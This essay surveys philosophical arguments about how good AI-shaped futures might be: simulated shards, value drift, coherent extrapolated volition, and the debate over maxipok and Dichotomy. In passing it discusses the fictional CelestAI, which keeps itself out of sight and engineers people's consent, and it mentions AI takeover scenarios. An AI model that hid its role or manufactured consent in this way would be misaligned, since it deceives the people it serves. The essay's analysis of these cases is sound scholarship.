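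Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, describes a future with simulations that people can share. Pollution and engineered diseases make the outside world too dangerous, so people upload themselves into virtual worlds, often with friends and family. They return from time to time in robot bodies to maintain the computers. Over a few centuries the biological population falls to zero, which the uploaded people consider historically important but do not mourn. Under the extinction criterion, this future is classified the same way as the shards. Under the control criterion, it seems not to be a catastrophe, provided the uploads still count as human, because they run their own infrastructure.

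### Existential ennui

John David Pressman calls the worry about isolation "existential ennui", and in "Varieties of Doom" he treats it as the outermost of several layers of fear about AI. Machines may take over people's jobs, but they may also become better friends, lovers and listeners than people are. Eventually they might satisfy every human desire at least as well as another human could.

Pressman thinks this fear lies behind some complaints that sound different, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's warning about "counterfeit people", because it is less humiliating to say that machines will cheat us than that they will outdo us. Even if the AI were kind and generous, people would still be inferior to it at everything. They might also be alone, since nobody would have a reason to put up with other people when they could spend the time with the AI.

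Pressman reads the invented ponies in "Friendship Is Optimal" as a way to prevent resentment. People find it hard enough to live alongside a human genius, and they would resent having CelestAI, which is better than them in all respects, as their only companion. So CelestAI gives each person a circle of friends at about their own level, which lets them forget that it is running the world. Pressman suspects that this would work.

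But it works by keeping the AI out of sight, which makes deception harder to remove than the table suggests. Someone who knew that CelestAI could do everything better than they could, including comforting their friends, might struggle to feel needed. A doctor in a shard could spend a century curing patients who fell ill only because the doctor enjoys curing people. Telling the doctor the truth might end the doctor's satisfaction. Learning that the AI is better at everything could also trouble someone in the comfortable solar system of an earlier case, where nothing is simulated.

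Letting people visit each other might not end the isolation either. In the novella, one character's shard occasionally connects to a coffee shop run by a friend, so the shards aren't completely separate. But a designed companion is never tired or distracted. After a few years of such company, ordinary humans might seem dull, and people would then be alone because they preferred it. Attachment to particular people offers some protection, since parents don't usually want to replace their children with better-behaved ones. It would protect a later generation less if they had grown up among designed companions and had few human ties.

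A hedonist has no objection to this as long as everyone is happy. Someone who thinks a good life includes being needed by other people, or loving someone who could have chosen otherwise, could see a very large loss. The two may agree about every detail of life in the simulations and still disagree, under the value criterion, about whether the outcome is catastrophic.

### Companions who can feel

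Pressman describes the ponies in the novella as full people who matter morally as much as the human they were made for, and CelestAI also gives them the same weight as humans. When one man uploads, his favourite pony from the game becomes a person only once CelestAI gives her a neural network of her own. Yampolskiy, by contrast, describes the other beings in a simulated universe as philosophical zombies, which behave exactly like conscious people but feel nothing.

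For a totalist, who adds up the well-being in every life, whether the companions are conscious could matter more than everything else about the case. Suppose eight billion people each have a thousand companions, and every life is equally good. If the companions are conscious, the shards contain just over eight trillion good lives. If they feel nothing, there are only eight billion, and a totalist would give this future about 0.1% of the value of the first, even though no human could tell the two apart.

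Conscious companions would also make the humans less isolated. Each person would live among companions who really liked them, although because an AI had designed them to. People disagree about how much that spoils a friendship. One might think designed fondness is no less sincere, since nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that make them fond of their friends. But it is less reassuring that a friend stays if they could never have grown tired of you.

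The companions' position is harder to defend. In the novella, one man's shard has about a hundred mares for every stallion, and the ponies are happy to be whatever he wants. They agree sincerely, because CelestAI designed them to. This is engineered consent again, and it goes further than getting a man drunk, since the ponies never had other wishes for CelestAI to overcome.

Yampolskiy's zombies avoid this problem, and he may need them because he wants users to be free to play a tyrant or a torturer. If the other inhabitants feel nothing, such cruelty harms nobody, but the user has no company. If they are conscious, a cruel user could torment a million people, and a future with enough such users might be worse than extinction. An AI could forbid cruelty to conscious inhabitants, but it would then have to decide whose values prevail, and separate universes were meant to avoid that question.

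People might also fail to recognize that simulated minds are conscious. Saad puts the chance that large-scale simulations with conscious minds become feasible at about 60%, if nothing halts technological progress in the next century. If they do, he gives about a 40% chance that people will run them on a large scale without believing that the minds inside are conscious. Together these imply a roughly 24% chance that people will fill simulated worlds with beings who can suffer and not believe those beings are conscious. Saad calls such scenarios speculative, and his figures are guesses. He counts a simulation as large-scale if it models at least tens of thousands of minds, so a single private simulation containing a small city would qualify.

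## Human values change, or one group's values prevail

In this case, humans survive, live in the real world and govern themselves, but by 2226 they want things that people today would find empty or repellent. For example, they might delete their grief after a funeral, replace their friends every few months, regard lifelong love as a mild illness, and spend holidays watching volunteers fight to the death. They are healthy, hold free elections and like their world.

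Human values might have changed gradually, without anyone intending it. Or one group's values might have prevailed, perhaps because that group had the most children or designed the AI tutors that taught other people's children. Either way, these values can still change, unlike those of a permanent ruler.

This future is not a catastrophe under the extinction criterion or the control criterion, since humans are alive and in charge. Under the value criterion, whether it is a catastrophe depends on whose values we use to measure the loss. By today's values, people in 2226 have given up much of what makes life worth living, though by their values, they might think our lives lack just as much.

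### Hanson on drifting values

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Robin Hanson argues that our descendants will likely soon have values we don't share, even if nobody builds advanced AI. He assumes that humans can absorb very different cultures, and that over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed at a rate that roughly follows technology and the economy. He also assumes that technology and the economy will probably change more than fifty times faster within the next century or so.

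If change happened fifty times faster than it does now, 200 years would bring as much change as 10,000 years at today's pace. The fiftyfold speedup is the most doubtful assumption, but a much smaller speedup could still produce the world of 2226.

Hanson adds that these descendants might arrive while we are still alive, and be more powerful than us. Older people could hope to retire quietly on their investments, but he doesn't think that would be guaranteed if each decade brought a thousand years' worth of cultural change. He sees only a few differences between this scenario and the feared one in which a single AI suddenly improves itself and takes over. The AI would be a machine, it would change faster, and it would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. One reader pointed out that this list omits the death of every human, which seems an important difference.

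*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) makes a similar argument against the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In Hanson's paraphrase, they claim that we can predict little about what a mind will want later from how it was trained, and that joyful minds are rare. They conclude that a powerful AI would want strange things, kill people to get them and create little of value. Hanson thinks the same reasoning would apply equally to any human descendants changed by culture or natural selection. Some replied that AI would change faster, or that human desires are harder to reshape. He answered that he expects human culture to change quickly too, and that culture makes people quite pliable.

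Even if Hanson is right that the two cases are alike, we may have reason to worry about both. Carlsmith points out that if future humans would by default create a world that was worthless to us even on reflection, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to steer it more.

Hanson takes drift seriously, but he also worries about the effects of preventing it. According to *Robin Hanson and I Talk About AI Risk*, he fears that a natural way to prevent drift would leave humanity so quiet that it settled no other stars for a billion years. This is presumably because distant colonists would be free to change.

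### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early proposal for a superintelligent AI, allows values to change in ways people would want if they understood the changes. It gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision but not his "volition", Yudkowsky's term for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

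A person's volition can also differ from their decision when they know all the relevant facts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting other people. Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a person who hates nobody. The murder would horrify that person, so Yudkowsky would not count it as part of Fred's volition.

Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. An AI guided by it would act on these wishes only where they agreed, though a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

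Yudkowsky also considers how far the improved self is from the present one. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree if someone explained. At a medium distance, he would need a long education first, and at a long distance, he would find his own volition incomprehensible. The AI should trust the improved self less as the distance grows, and should be more willing to prevent things than to bring them about. In his example, our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. That may be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying today's cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with them.

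The proposal judges the world of 2226 by whether people today would come to want it if they knew what its inhabitants know. A widow today might read a hundred accounts of people having their grief deleted and decide that her descendants were right to allow it. If she would agree only after her mind had changed so much that she couldn't recognise it as her own, the proposal gives her agreement much less weight.

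People's wishes might not converge even then. If those wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that he considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he published it, because he had confused a procedure for starting the AI with a description of a nice place to live. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a later version in which the AI would do only what most existing humans would predictably want. Nearly everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips, but it is much less clear that they would agree about eliminating grief.

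### Whether the present may steer at all

The people who invented such a procedure and the people whose wishes it used would both have great influence over everyone born later. In his 2024 essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", Carlsmith asks what could entitle them to that influence.

Carlsmith starts from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, which imagines a generation that learns to decide what all later generations will value. Lewis calls these people "the conditioners". He thinks parents and teachers have traditionally passed on a moral law that they believed bound them too, like old birds teaching young ones to fly. The conditioners no longer believe in such a law, so they shape people as a poultry-keeper shapes birds, for purposes the birds know nothing about. Lewis considers this tyranny. Carlsmith notes that even a fair, worldwide vote, if held in only one generation,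 would give a tiny number of people influence over a vast number of others.

But Carlsmith thinks Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only paperclips. You divert it to a button that will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and will be glad to exist. You haven't brainwashed Alice, because she never existed, and you haven't enslaved Bob, who can do whatever he likes. Carlsmith thinks most influence on future generations works this way, by changing who is born.

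Carlsmith uses the example of a dictator who populates the future with happy, loyal copies of himself to show that someone can tyrannize the future without brainwashing anybody. The distinction between altering someone and creating someone new also doesn't fully excuse AI developers, who change a model's motivations by adjusting it repeatedly during training. If the model has interests of its own, this could be more like altering Alice than creating Bob.

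People alive today could also decline to steer the future's values. Those values would then depend on chance, natural selection and whoever else was still trying to influence them. Carlsmith doesn't see why any of these should have a better claim to shape them than we do. He would allow some steering, but he wants humanity to become far wiser before it makes irreversible choices.

### A visitor from 10,000 years ago

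Human values have already changed enough that our distant ancestors would find us strange. A woman from 10,000 years ago who visited a modern city might admire the hospitals but be appalled that people live among strangers and pay others to look after their parents.

She might also find more to like than a farmer from a few centuries ago would. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by Lantz, presents a conversation in which Hanson argues that wealth has relaxed the pressures that once made people adopt farmers' values. In his view, people are still obedient at work, like farmers, but at home they have partly returned to foragers' habits, such as travel, art and democracy. The other speaker, who distinguishes surface values from underlying ones, enjoys broccoli and wouldn't mind enjoying a different food instead, but she wouldn't want to stop caring whether she enjoyed her food. Our visitor could dislike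 nearly all the surface values of modern life and still recognise underlying ones such as friendship, courage and care for children.

Hanson would stress that nobody gave her a veto. He thinks that if people had known which changes were coming, most would have voted against most of them, and that long-term progress, if there has been any, happened partly because they didn't know. We are glad our ancestors didn't stop it, and that seems to be a reason for us not to stop the next changes.

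Carlsmith doesn't think our gladness about how our values turned out is a good test of whether they improved. Almost anyone is glad that the process that created them didn't produce people with different values. If we created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad we hadn't interfered. If a society has a 95% chance of approving of its own values whether they are better or worse than its ancestors', its approval is no evidence of progress.

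Hanson says in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235* that changes in values typically come at the end of a fight between factions, and that the winners then tell stories about why everyone should be happy with the result. He asks how far we can trust the winners. People who started on the losing side and changed their minds after hearing the arguments would be better witnesses.

Carlsmith's test for a change in values is whether the ancestors would be glad of it on reflection. His example is Aristotle, who defended slavery. If we could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong and he came to agree, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of volition. Hanson can't easily use this test, because he denies that reasoning has had much to do with how values change. If the ancients would be horrified by us even after full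 reflection, following their example would probably leave us horrified by our own descendants. Carlsmith suspects the ancients would be less horrified than Hanson thinks.

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI would consider what the visitor would want if she understood our world. But an AI following the proposal 10,000 years ago would have been more ready to prevent changes than to promote them. It might therefore have blocked changes that people of her time could have welcomed only after a long education, including some that we now think were obviously good.

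### Growth and corruption

These arguments suggest three signs that a change in values is growth. The people who held the old values would endorse the change on reflection, nobody manipulated them into it, and they or their descendants can still change back.

People must endorse a change in their values before it happens, since almost everyone approves afterwards. Carlsmith's questions about influence help identify manipulation. He asks whether people consented, understood what they were getting into, and could refuse, and how the influence worked. He would be happy for someone to try to change his values by describing thought experiments, but not by directly rewiring his brain. The ability to change back matters because people may misjudge whether a change was endorsed or manipulated.

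The first sign is hard to apply to children. A toddler doesn't yet have settled values by which to approve or disapprove of learning to share, so parents have to create some of the values the child will later use to judge them.

The signs can also conflict. Suppose that after thirty years of open debate, nearly every adult chooses a treatment that removes the capacity for hatred. Nobody lies to them or pressures them, and no amount of further thought would change their minds. But the treatment can't be undone, and their children will inherit its effects. Those children will never know what it is like to hate, and may be unable to understand why anyone would want to.

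This looks like growth by the first two signs but not by the third. Keeping the change reversible might mean leaving some people able to hate, and some of them might kill. Permanence alone doesn't make the treatment corruption, but it does make any hidden error much more harmful. If hatred of injustice turned out to be what made people resist tyrants, nobody would be left who could notice the loss. So an irreversible change needs much stronger evidence of endorsement than a reversible one, which fits Yudkowsky's preference for caution.

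Avoiding manipulation can also conflict with getting good results. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi about to shoot five children. You can stop him only with a drugged dart that will permanently make him kind, a change he would not consent to even on reflection. Carlsmith thinks you may fire the dart because the man is about to commit murder, so firing it can be justified even if the change in him isn't growth. Carlsmith would judge the dart very differently if you used it on a peaceful neighbour who merely liked collecting paperclips.

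### Whether reflection would bring people together

Asking what "we" would endorse assumes that people would endorse roughly the same things. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Different moral theories agree about familiar cases, such as not stealing from the poor, partly because people built the theories to fit those cases. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares the theories to train lines that share stops for a while and then end on opposite sides of the map. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness as possible, and a negative utilitarian wants as little suffering as possible. They could run a charity together for years. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with happiness, while the negative utilitarian might prefer an empty universe because nothing in it could suffer.

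Carlsmith applies this to Yudkowsky's view that human values are fragile. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experiences, or with a life in an experience machine. Yudkowsky's examples imply that such values would ruin the future. If small differences in values ruin the future when a powerful agent acts on them, then many humans are as dangerous to each other's values as a paperclip maximiser. In the extreme, you could trust only your present self, since your values might change within a year.

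Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion and thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than an AI that only wants to make paperclips. Part of the danger depends on the assumption that one agent gets everything. People with different values can share a world tolerably well if none of them can remake all of it.

### "No Easy Eutopia"

In their 2025 essay "No Easy Eutopia", William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought argue that even a future nearly everyone alive today would welcome might have lost most of its possible value. As an example, they describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, all extremely happy and free to live almost as they like. Science advances safely, nature recovers, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

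They then offer a choice between this utopia for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. They define value by such gambles, so anyone who prefers the utopia values it at more than a tenth of the best future. They intuitively strongly prefer the utopia themselves, but they believe this intuition is mistaken.

One of their reasons is that a society can be living through a moral catastrophe without most people noticing. Wealth and knowledge have not prevented tens of billions of farmed animals from living in misery every year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being.

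They also think the value of the future is more like a product of several factors than a sum. If a society scores 100% on four factors and 5% on a fifth, it achieves 5% of the possible value. How a society handles digital minds could be one such factor. People may create misery on an enormous scale if they treat conscious machines as tools, or waste most of the universe if they devote it to machines that feel nothing. Refusing to make any digital minds avoids both mistakes, but could forgo most of the good lives that might have existed.

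Population ethics, the study of how the number of people and the quality of their lives affect a world's value, has no safe option either. Suppose a society must choose between a trillion people, each with a well-being of 2, and a billion people, each with a well-being of 100.

| View | A trillion people at 2 | A billion people at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism, which adds up everyone's well-being | 2 trillion | 100 billion |
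| A critical-level view, which counts only well-being above 5 and subtracts any shortfall | −3 trillion | 95 billion |

A society could think carefully about whether to have the smaller or the larger population and still be badly wrong. The smaller one loses 95% of the available value if totalism is right, and the larger one is worse than having nobody at all if the critical-level view is right.

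As with Pressman's list of traits, the chance of getting every question right depends on how many such questions there are and whether the answers are independent. With eight questions and an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting them all right is about 17%. It would be 80% if any society wise enough to get population ethics right also got the rest right.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument also depends on how value grows with resources. If value grows in proportion to resources, a near-best future must use almost all the galaxies within reach in the best way, whereas the common-sense utopia uses hardly any. If there is a low upper limit on value, a modest civilisation might come close to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think most views with such a limit are still demanding or have implausible consequences. For example, if goods and bads have separate limits,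 devoting even one part in 10^22 of all resources to bad things could keep the future from being mostly great.

If a theory implies that a hundred billion happy, free people have missed nearly everything that matters, that may be a reason to doubt the theory rather than accept the implication. MacAskill and Moorhouse trust the theoretical considerations more than their intuition about the utopia, and readers who don't will find their conclusion much less convincing.

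### The charge that lost value favours one outlook

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that researchers should stop defining existential risk by lost value. They think the usual definitions grew out of a "Techno-Utopian Approach" that combines transhumanism, which values moving beyond the present human form; total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total well-being; and strong longtermism, which can give the far future priority over people now alive. They argue that few people hold all three views, and that basing the study of humanity's survival on them is undemocratic.

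They point out that Bostrom's definition counts as existential catastrophes both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years in which people live sustainably and equally but make no major technological progress. Many people would call the second outcome a success.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence about public opinion is weaker. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were male. But philosophers aren't a sample of the public, and an association's membership doesn't show how many outsiders share some of its ideas. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist premises. They also say that an unrepresentative view may be true, but that relying on it alone is risky.

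Newer definitions leave "value" or "potential" open, but Cremer and Kemp think this can hide assumptions instead of removing them. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't know whether they have protected their potential before deciding what it is. They add that Ord's book already describes that potential largely in terms of enhanced humans spreading through space, and treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe without explaining why.

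They would rather separate the scientific study of extinction and global catastrophes from the ethics of what makes a society good. This would help prevent some confusion, such as when journalists report Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction. The drawback is that a permanent slave state that kept its population alive would not be an extinction risk, and counting it as a catastrophe requires some view about what makes it bad.

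Cremer and Kemp accept this. They write that we have to define what is morally valuable to identify a dystopia, and suggest beginning with dystopias that most theories of value would reject. So their criticism is strongest as a complaint about which values researchers use and who chooses them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition can be used with different values. Someone who values equality and sustainability can apply it and conclude that very little is lost in the billion quiet years.

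A list of widely rejected dystopias would probably include the slave state, but it might not include the world of 2226, where people are free and healthy and the fighters have volunteered. Cremer and Kemp would leave disputed cases to democratic deliberation. But the people who will live in 2226 can't take part, and they might vote to keep a world that a majority today might vote to call a catastrophe.

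## Ranking futures by value in place of a yes-or-no verdict

If one person thinks the world of 2226 has kept 95% of what matters and another thinks it has kept 60%, both could still say it is no catastrophe, and asking them only that would hide their disagreement. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi propose comparing futures by how much value they contain, so that a small permanent loss counts whether or not anyone would call it a catastrophe. They argue against maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb for people who want to do the most good for everyone, including people not yet born.

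### Maxipok and its line

Maxipok is short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom argued that the future could be so large that an existential catastrophe would destroy an astronomical amount of value, so even slightly reducing the probability of catastrophe would do more good than almost anything else a person could do.

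Someone following maxipok has to know which outcomes are OK and how likely they are, but not how good the OK ones are. This makes the rule simple, but its advice depends heavily on where the line for catastrophe falls, and can change even when the futures and their probabilities stay the same. Suppose one policy gives an even chance of a free future, worth 100, or extinction, worth 0. Another policy is certain to lead to the comfortable, powerless future, worth 40. If a catastrophe has to destroy more than 90% of the value, the second policy is certain to be OK, so maxipok favours it. If destroying more than half is enough, the second policy guarantees a catastrophe, so maxipok favours the first.

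Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, had already questioned whether the size of the future supports maxipok in particular. That size gives people an equally good reason to care about any "trajectory change", his term for a lasting shift in how the future unfolds. Preventing extinction is an extreme example. A smaller one is the American constitution, which could easily have been different and is now hard to change. Beckstead agreed that preventing extinction would be better than making the future a millionth better. But a smaller problem can still be the better one to work on, depending on how much others are already doing and how much difference more work would make.

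Bostrom replied that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, because the term includes getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state. He said the concept is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad. If their value varies continuously, people would need "a more complicated calculation".

### Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the assumption that would make the line harmless. In their precise version, the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe has two clusters of possible values, one near zero and one very high, with little probability between them, and nothing people do can move the future outside these clusters.

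If every likely future is worth either less than 2 or more than 95, it doesn't matter whether the line for existential catastrophe is at 10 or at 50. MacAskill and Assadi accept that maxipok would then be good advice, provided that people can change the chance of ending up in the lower cluster and that differences within a cluster are small compared with the gap between the two clusters. They don't dispute either assumption. Under those conditions, any action that is close to the best overall will also be close to the best at reducing existential risk.

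### The world-government example

To show what can happen without Dichotomy, they imagine that small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making future civilisation 5% less valuable at all times. Under Maxipok, the world government is the better choice because it raises the chance of an OK outcome from 99% to 100%.

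Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it. Write x for the action, and b for a baseline in which one wastes the time or money. The action's gain in expected value is

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

An action's value relative to a baseline has two parts. Its existential impact comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and its trajectory impact comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. If a catastrophe is worth 0, an action's expected value is P × K, where P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if it is avoided. The two parts then add up to P_xK_x − P_bK_b, where x is the action and b is the baseline.

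P_b is 0.99 and P_x is 1. If K_b is 100, K_x is 95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Forming the world government therefore lowers expected value by 4, from 99 to 95. A 5% loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe under Greaves's test if the fraction α is large, so someone following maxipok would ignore it.

The result depends heavily on the two percentages, as some variations show.

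| Action | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| World government as described | +1 | −5 | −4 |
| The same, if the risk it removes is 6% | +6 | −5 | +1 |
| The same, if the loss of value is 0.5% | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| A treaty on sharing out space that adds 2% to the future's value and leaves the 1% risk as it was | 0 | +1.98 | +1.98 |

Maxipok favours the world government in the first three rows and gives no reason to sign the treaty in the fourth. The example also leaves out risks after this century. If the 1% risk returned every century, humanity would have only about a 94% chance of surviving six centuries without the world government. A government that prevented the risk each time would be worth having despite its drawbacks, provided nearly all of the future's value came later.

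### Whether surviving societies become good

Bostrom gave one defence of Dichotomy in his reply to Beckstead, where he mentioned the idea that many good enough civilisations would approach the best course over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity capturing any object that comes close enough. A society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%.

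They also consider an argument for this based on how people spend money. People soon run out of things they want for themselves, but their wish to do good may have no such limit. Suppose the benefit someone gets from spending one more unit on themselves is 100 divided by what they already spend on themselves, while a unit spent on doing good always gives them a benefit of 1. They will spend 100 units on themselves and the rest on doing good, which is half their money if they have 200 units and 99.99% if they have a million. With a million units, even a person who cared a hundred times less about doing good would spend 99% on it. So if future people are enormously rich, a weak desire to do good might be enough.

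MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires also have no natural limit. A person might want to live as long as possible or collect galaxies. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive can stop once they succeed, but if many people want this, they will keep trying to outdo each other. Others might spend all their resources on a mistaken morality, for example by building endless temples to their god. A permanent dictator could refuse to hear moral arguments at all.

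One reader suggested that people who want to do whatever is right, but are unsure what that is, might come to agree as they share evidence. This seems plausible, but it wouldn't apply to people with more specific aims. For example, someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows can agree on all the facts and still want different things.

### Whether value has a low ceiling

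Dichotomy could also hold if value has an upper limit that makes the best futures easy to reach. In one such theory, a world's value rises quickly with total well-being and then levels off, following a function such as the hyperbolic tangent. With that function, one unit of well-being gives 76% of the maximum value, two give 96%, and three give more than 99%. If MacAskill and Moorhouse's common-sense utopia contained three units, a civilisation a billion times larger could add less than 1%, so nearly every decent future would be close to the best.

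This fits many people's intuitions about the utopia, but the ceiling has to be at a convenient height, low enough for most surviving societies to approach it and high enough that we aren't almost there already, since the case for maxipok assumes that the future could be vastly better than the present.

Oddly, a ceiling also makes the amount of good people can do today depend on how well ancient societies and distant aliens fared, because their well-being counts towards the total. If there are a great many aliens, humanity can move the total only a tiny distance along the curve, and over such a short distance a smooth curve is almost straight. Someone who accepts the ceiling should then compare the good futures open to us much as someone who rejects it would.

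MacAskill and Assadi's most serious objection is that badness seems to have no similar limit. They describe a "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which all the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A future with ten times as many such beings seems many times worse, perhaps ten times.

Suppose the common-sense utopia is almost as good as a future can be, while badness keeps growing with the resources people devote to it. About 10^22 star systems are within reach. If there were more than a 1 in 10^22 chance that someone would fill them all with as much suffering as possible, humanity's survival would be bad in expectation. Anyone who accepted this would have to prefer extinction, which is the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

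### Whether the best uses of resources far exceed the rest

The remaining defence is that the best use of matter and energy is so much better than ordinary uses that any future without it is almost worthless by comparison. This could be true even if value has no ceiling and societies do not converge. MacAskill and Assadi call this best use "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be a computer that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. In their precise version of the claim, the ordinary uses that do some good are, on average, less than a thousandth as valuable as the near-best ones.

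The claim depends on how people are likely to use resources, and they don't choose at random. It therefore doesn't follow from the fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. Almost every possible arrangement also fails to be a working car, yet carmakers build cars without trouble.

The better evidence comes from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one preliminary survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That suggests a wide range, but it doesn't come close to showing a thousandfold difference.

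Research on perception gives some evidence against very large differences in how good experiences are. The strength of a sensation tends to rise with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling of a sound's intensity adds about the same amount of loudness. Pleasure may work similarly. But this pattern might hold only within one kind of experience. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding a baby is many times better than eating ice cream.

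MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to compare ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives with three days of the best experience possible, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the ten years is treating the best possible experience as less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have had. MacAskill and Assadi think most people would prefer the ten years or find the choice unclear, but they concede this may only show a lack of imagination. Natural selection favored intense pain more strongly than intense joy, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a minute but can't gain nearly as much so quickly. Minds with a different origin might be capable of joys we can't picture.

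They remain undecided about the claim, which seems right given how indirect the evidence is.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium is far better than everything else, the future might contain any amount of it. Different groups could settle different parts of space, and only some might make valorium. If the valorium makers controlled 30% of the resources, the future would achieve about 30% of the possible value, which is well outside both clusters. Raising their share to 31% would add as much value as removing a 1% risk of extinction from a future worth 100.

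The division might also last. MacAskill and Assadi think a group that held a star system could probably defend it against a much stronger attacker, because the distances between stars are enormous and defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust and threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If so, each group could keep the share it had when settlement began indefinitely.

The reader who suggested that people might come to agree by sharing evidence also objected that dividing the future among enough groups might support Dichotomy. Suppose each group independently has a 30% chance of using its resources well. With three equal groups, the future could achieve none, a third, two thirds or all of the possible value. With a thousand, it would nearly always achieve between 27% and 33%. Surviving futures would then be about equally valuable, and changing one group would hardly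 affect the total. This is a good objection if the groups are independent. But they might all inherit the same law about digital minds, or all descend from settlers chosen by the same few governments, and changing that law or the choice of settlers could shift the average across all the groups.

MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is that nobody should be confident about how value is distributed across possible futures. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that half of possible futures are worth 0 and half are worth 100, and a 50% chance that their values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. You should then think there is a 40% chance that the future will be worth between 10 and 90. A yes-or-no line can therefore still cause problems even if you think Dichotomy is as likely as not.

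They admit this argument is too quick. If Dichotomy would make the best futures a thousand times better, it could dominate the calculation even if it were unlikely to be true. But there is no agreed way to compare amounts of value between moral theories. The same method would give even more weight to a theory on which valorium is 100,000 times better than other uses, and then to one on which it is ten billion times better. Unless one's confidence in these theories falls as fast as the stakes rise, the expected value of the best use grows without limit.

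Maxipok would not need Dichotomy if existential catastrophes had permanent effects and the effects of everything else faded over time. MacAskill and Assadi reject that view because they think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They add that the view would support a different rule, maximising the chance that civilisation of human origin survives. Under that rule, even an AI takeover that killed every human would not count as a failure if the AIs carried on, and people would have little reason to work on AI alignment.

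### Cotton-Barratt's weaker Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi posted a summary, *Against Maxipok* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had written the expected-value definition of existential catastrophe with Ord, objected in the replies that a rule of thumb can't be false, because nobody expects it to be right every time (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). He argued that the fair test is how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might have used. A single example like the world government shows only that maxipok sometimes fails.

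Cotton-Barratt also thought MacAskill and Assadi had chosen an especially strong version of maxipok, which needs an especially strong version of Dichotomy. He found a weaker version more plausible, in which most of the things people could lock in that would predictably move the long-term future away from the best outcomes would leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Those would therefore be existential catastrophes, and someone following maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. He emphasised "most", and accepted that a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't would be an exception.

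He offered this as an intuition, but MacAskill's own work with Moorhouse gives it some support. If the value of the future is the product of several factors, a society that scores 30% on each of four achieves less than 1% of what is possible, while one that scores 95% on each achieves 81%. A society that thinks well about one factor may also think well about the others, which would make futures of very low or very high value more likely. Futures in between would still be possible, since a society that scores 70% on all four achieves 24%.

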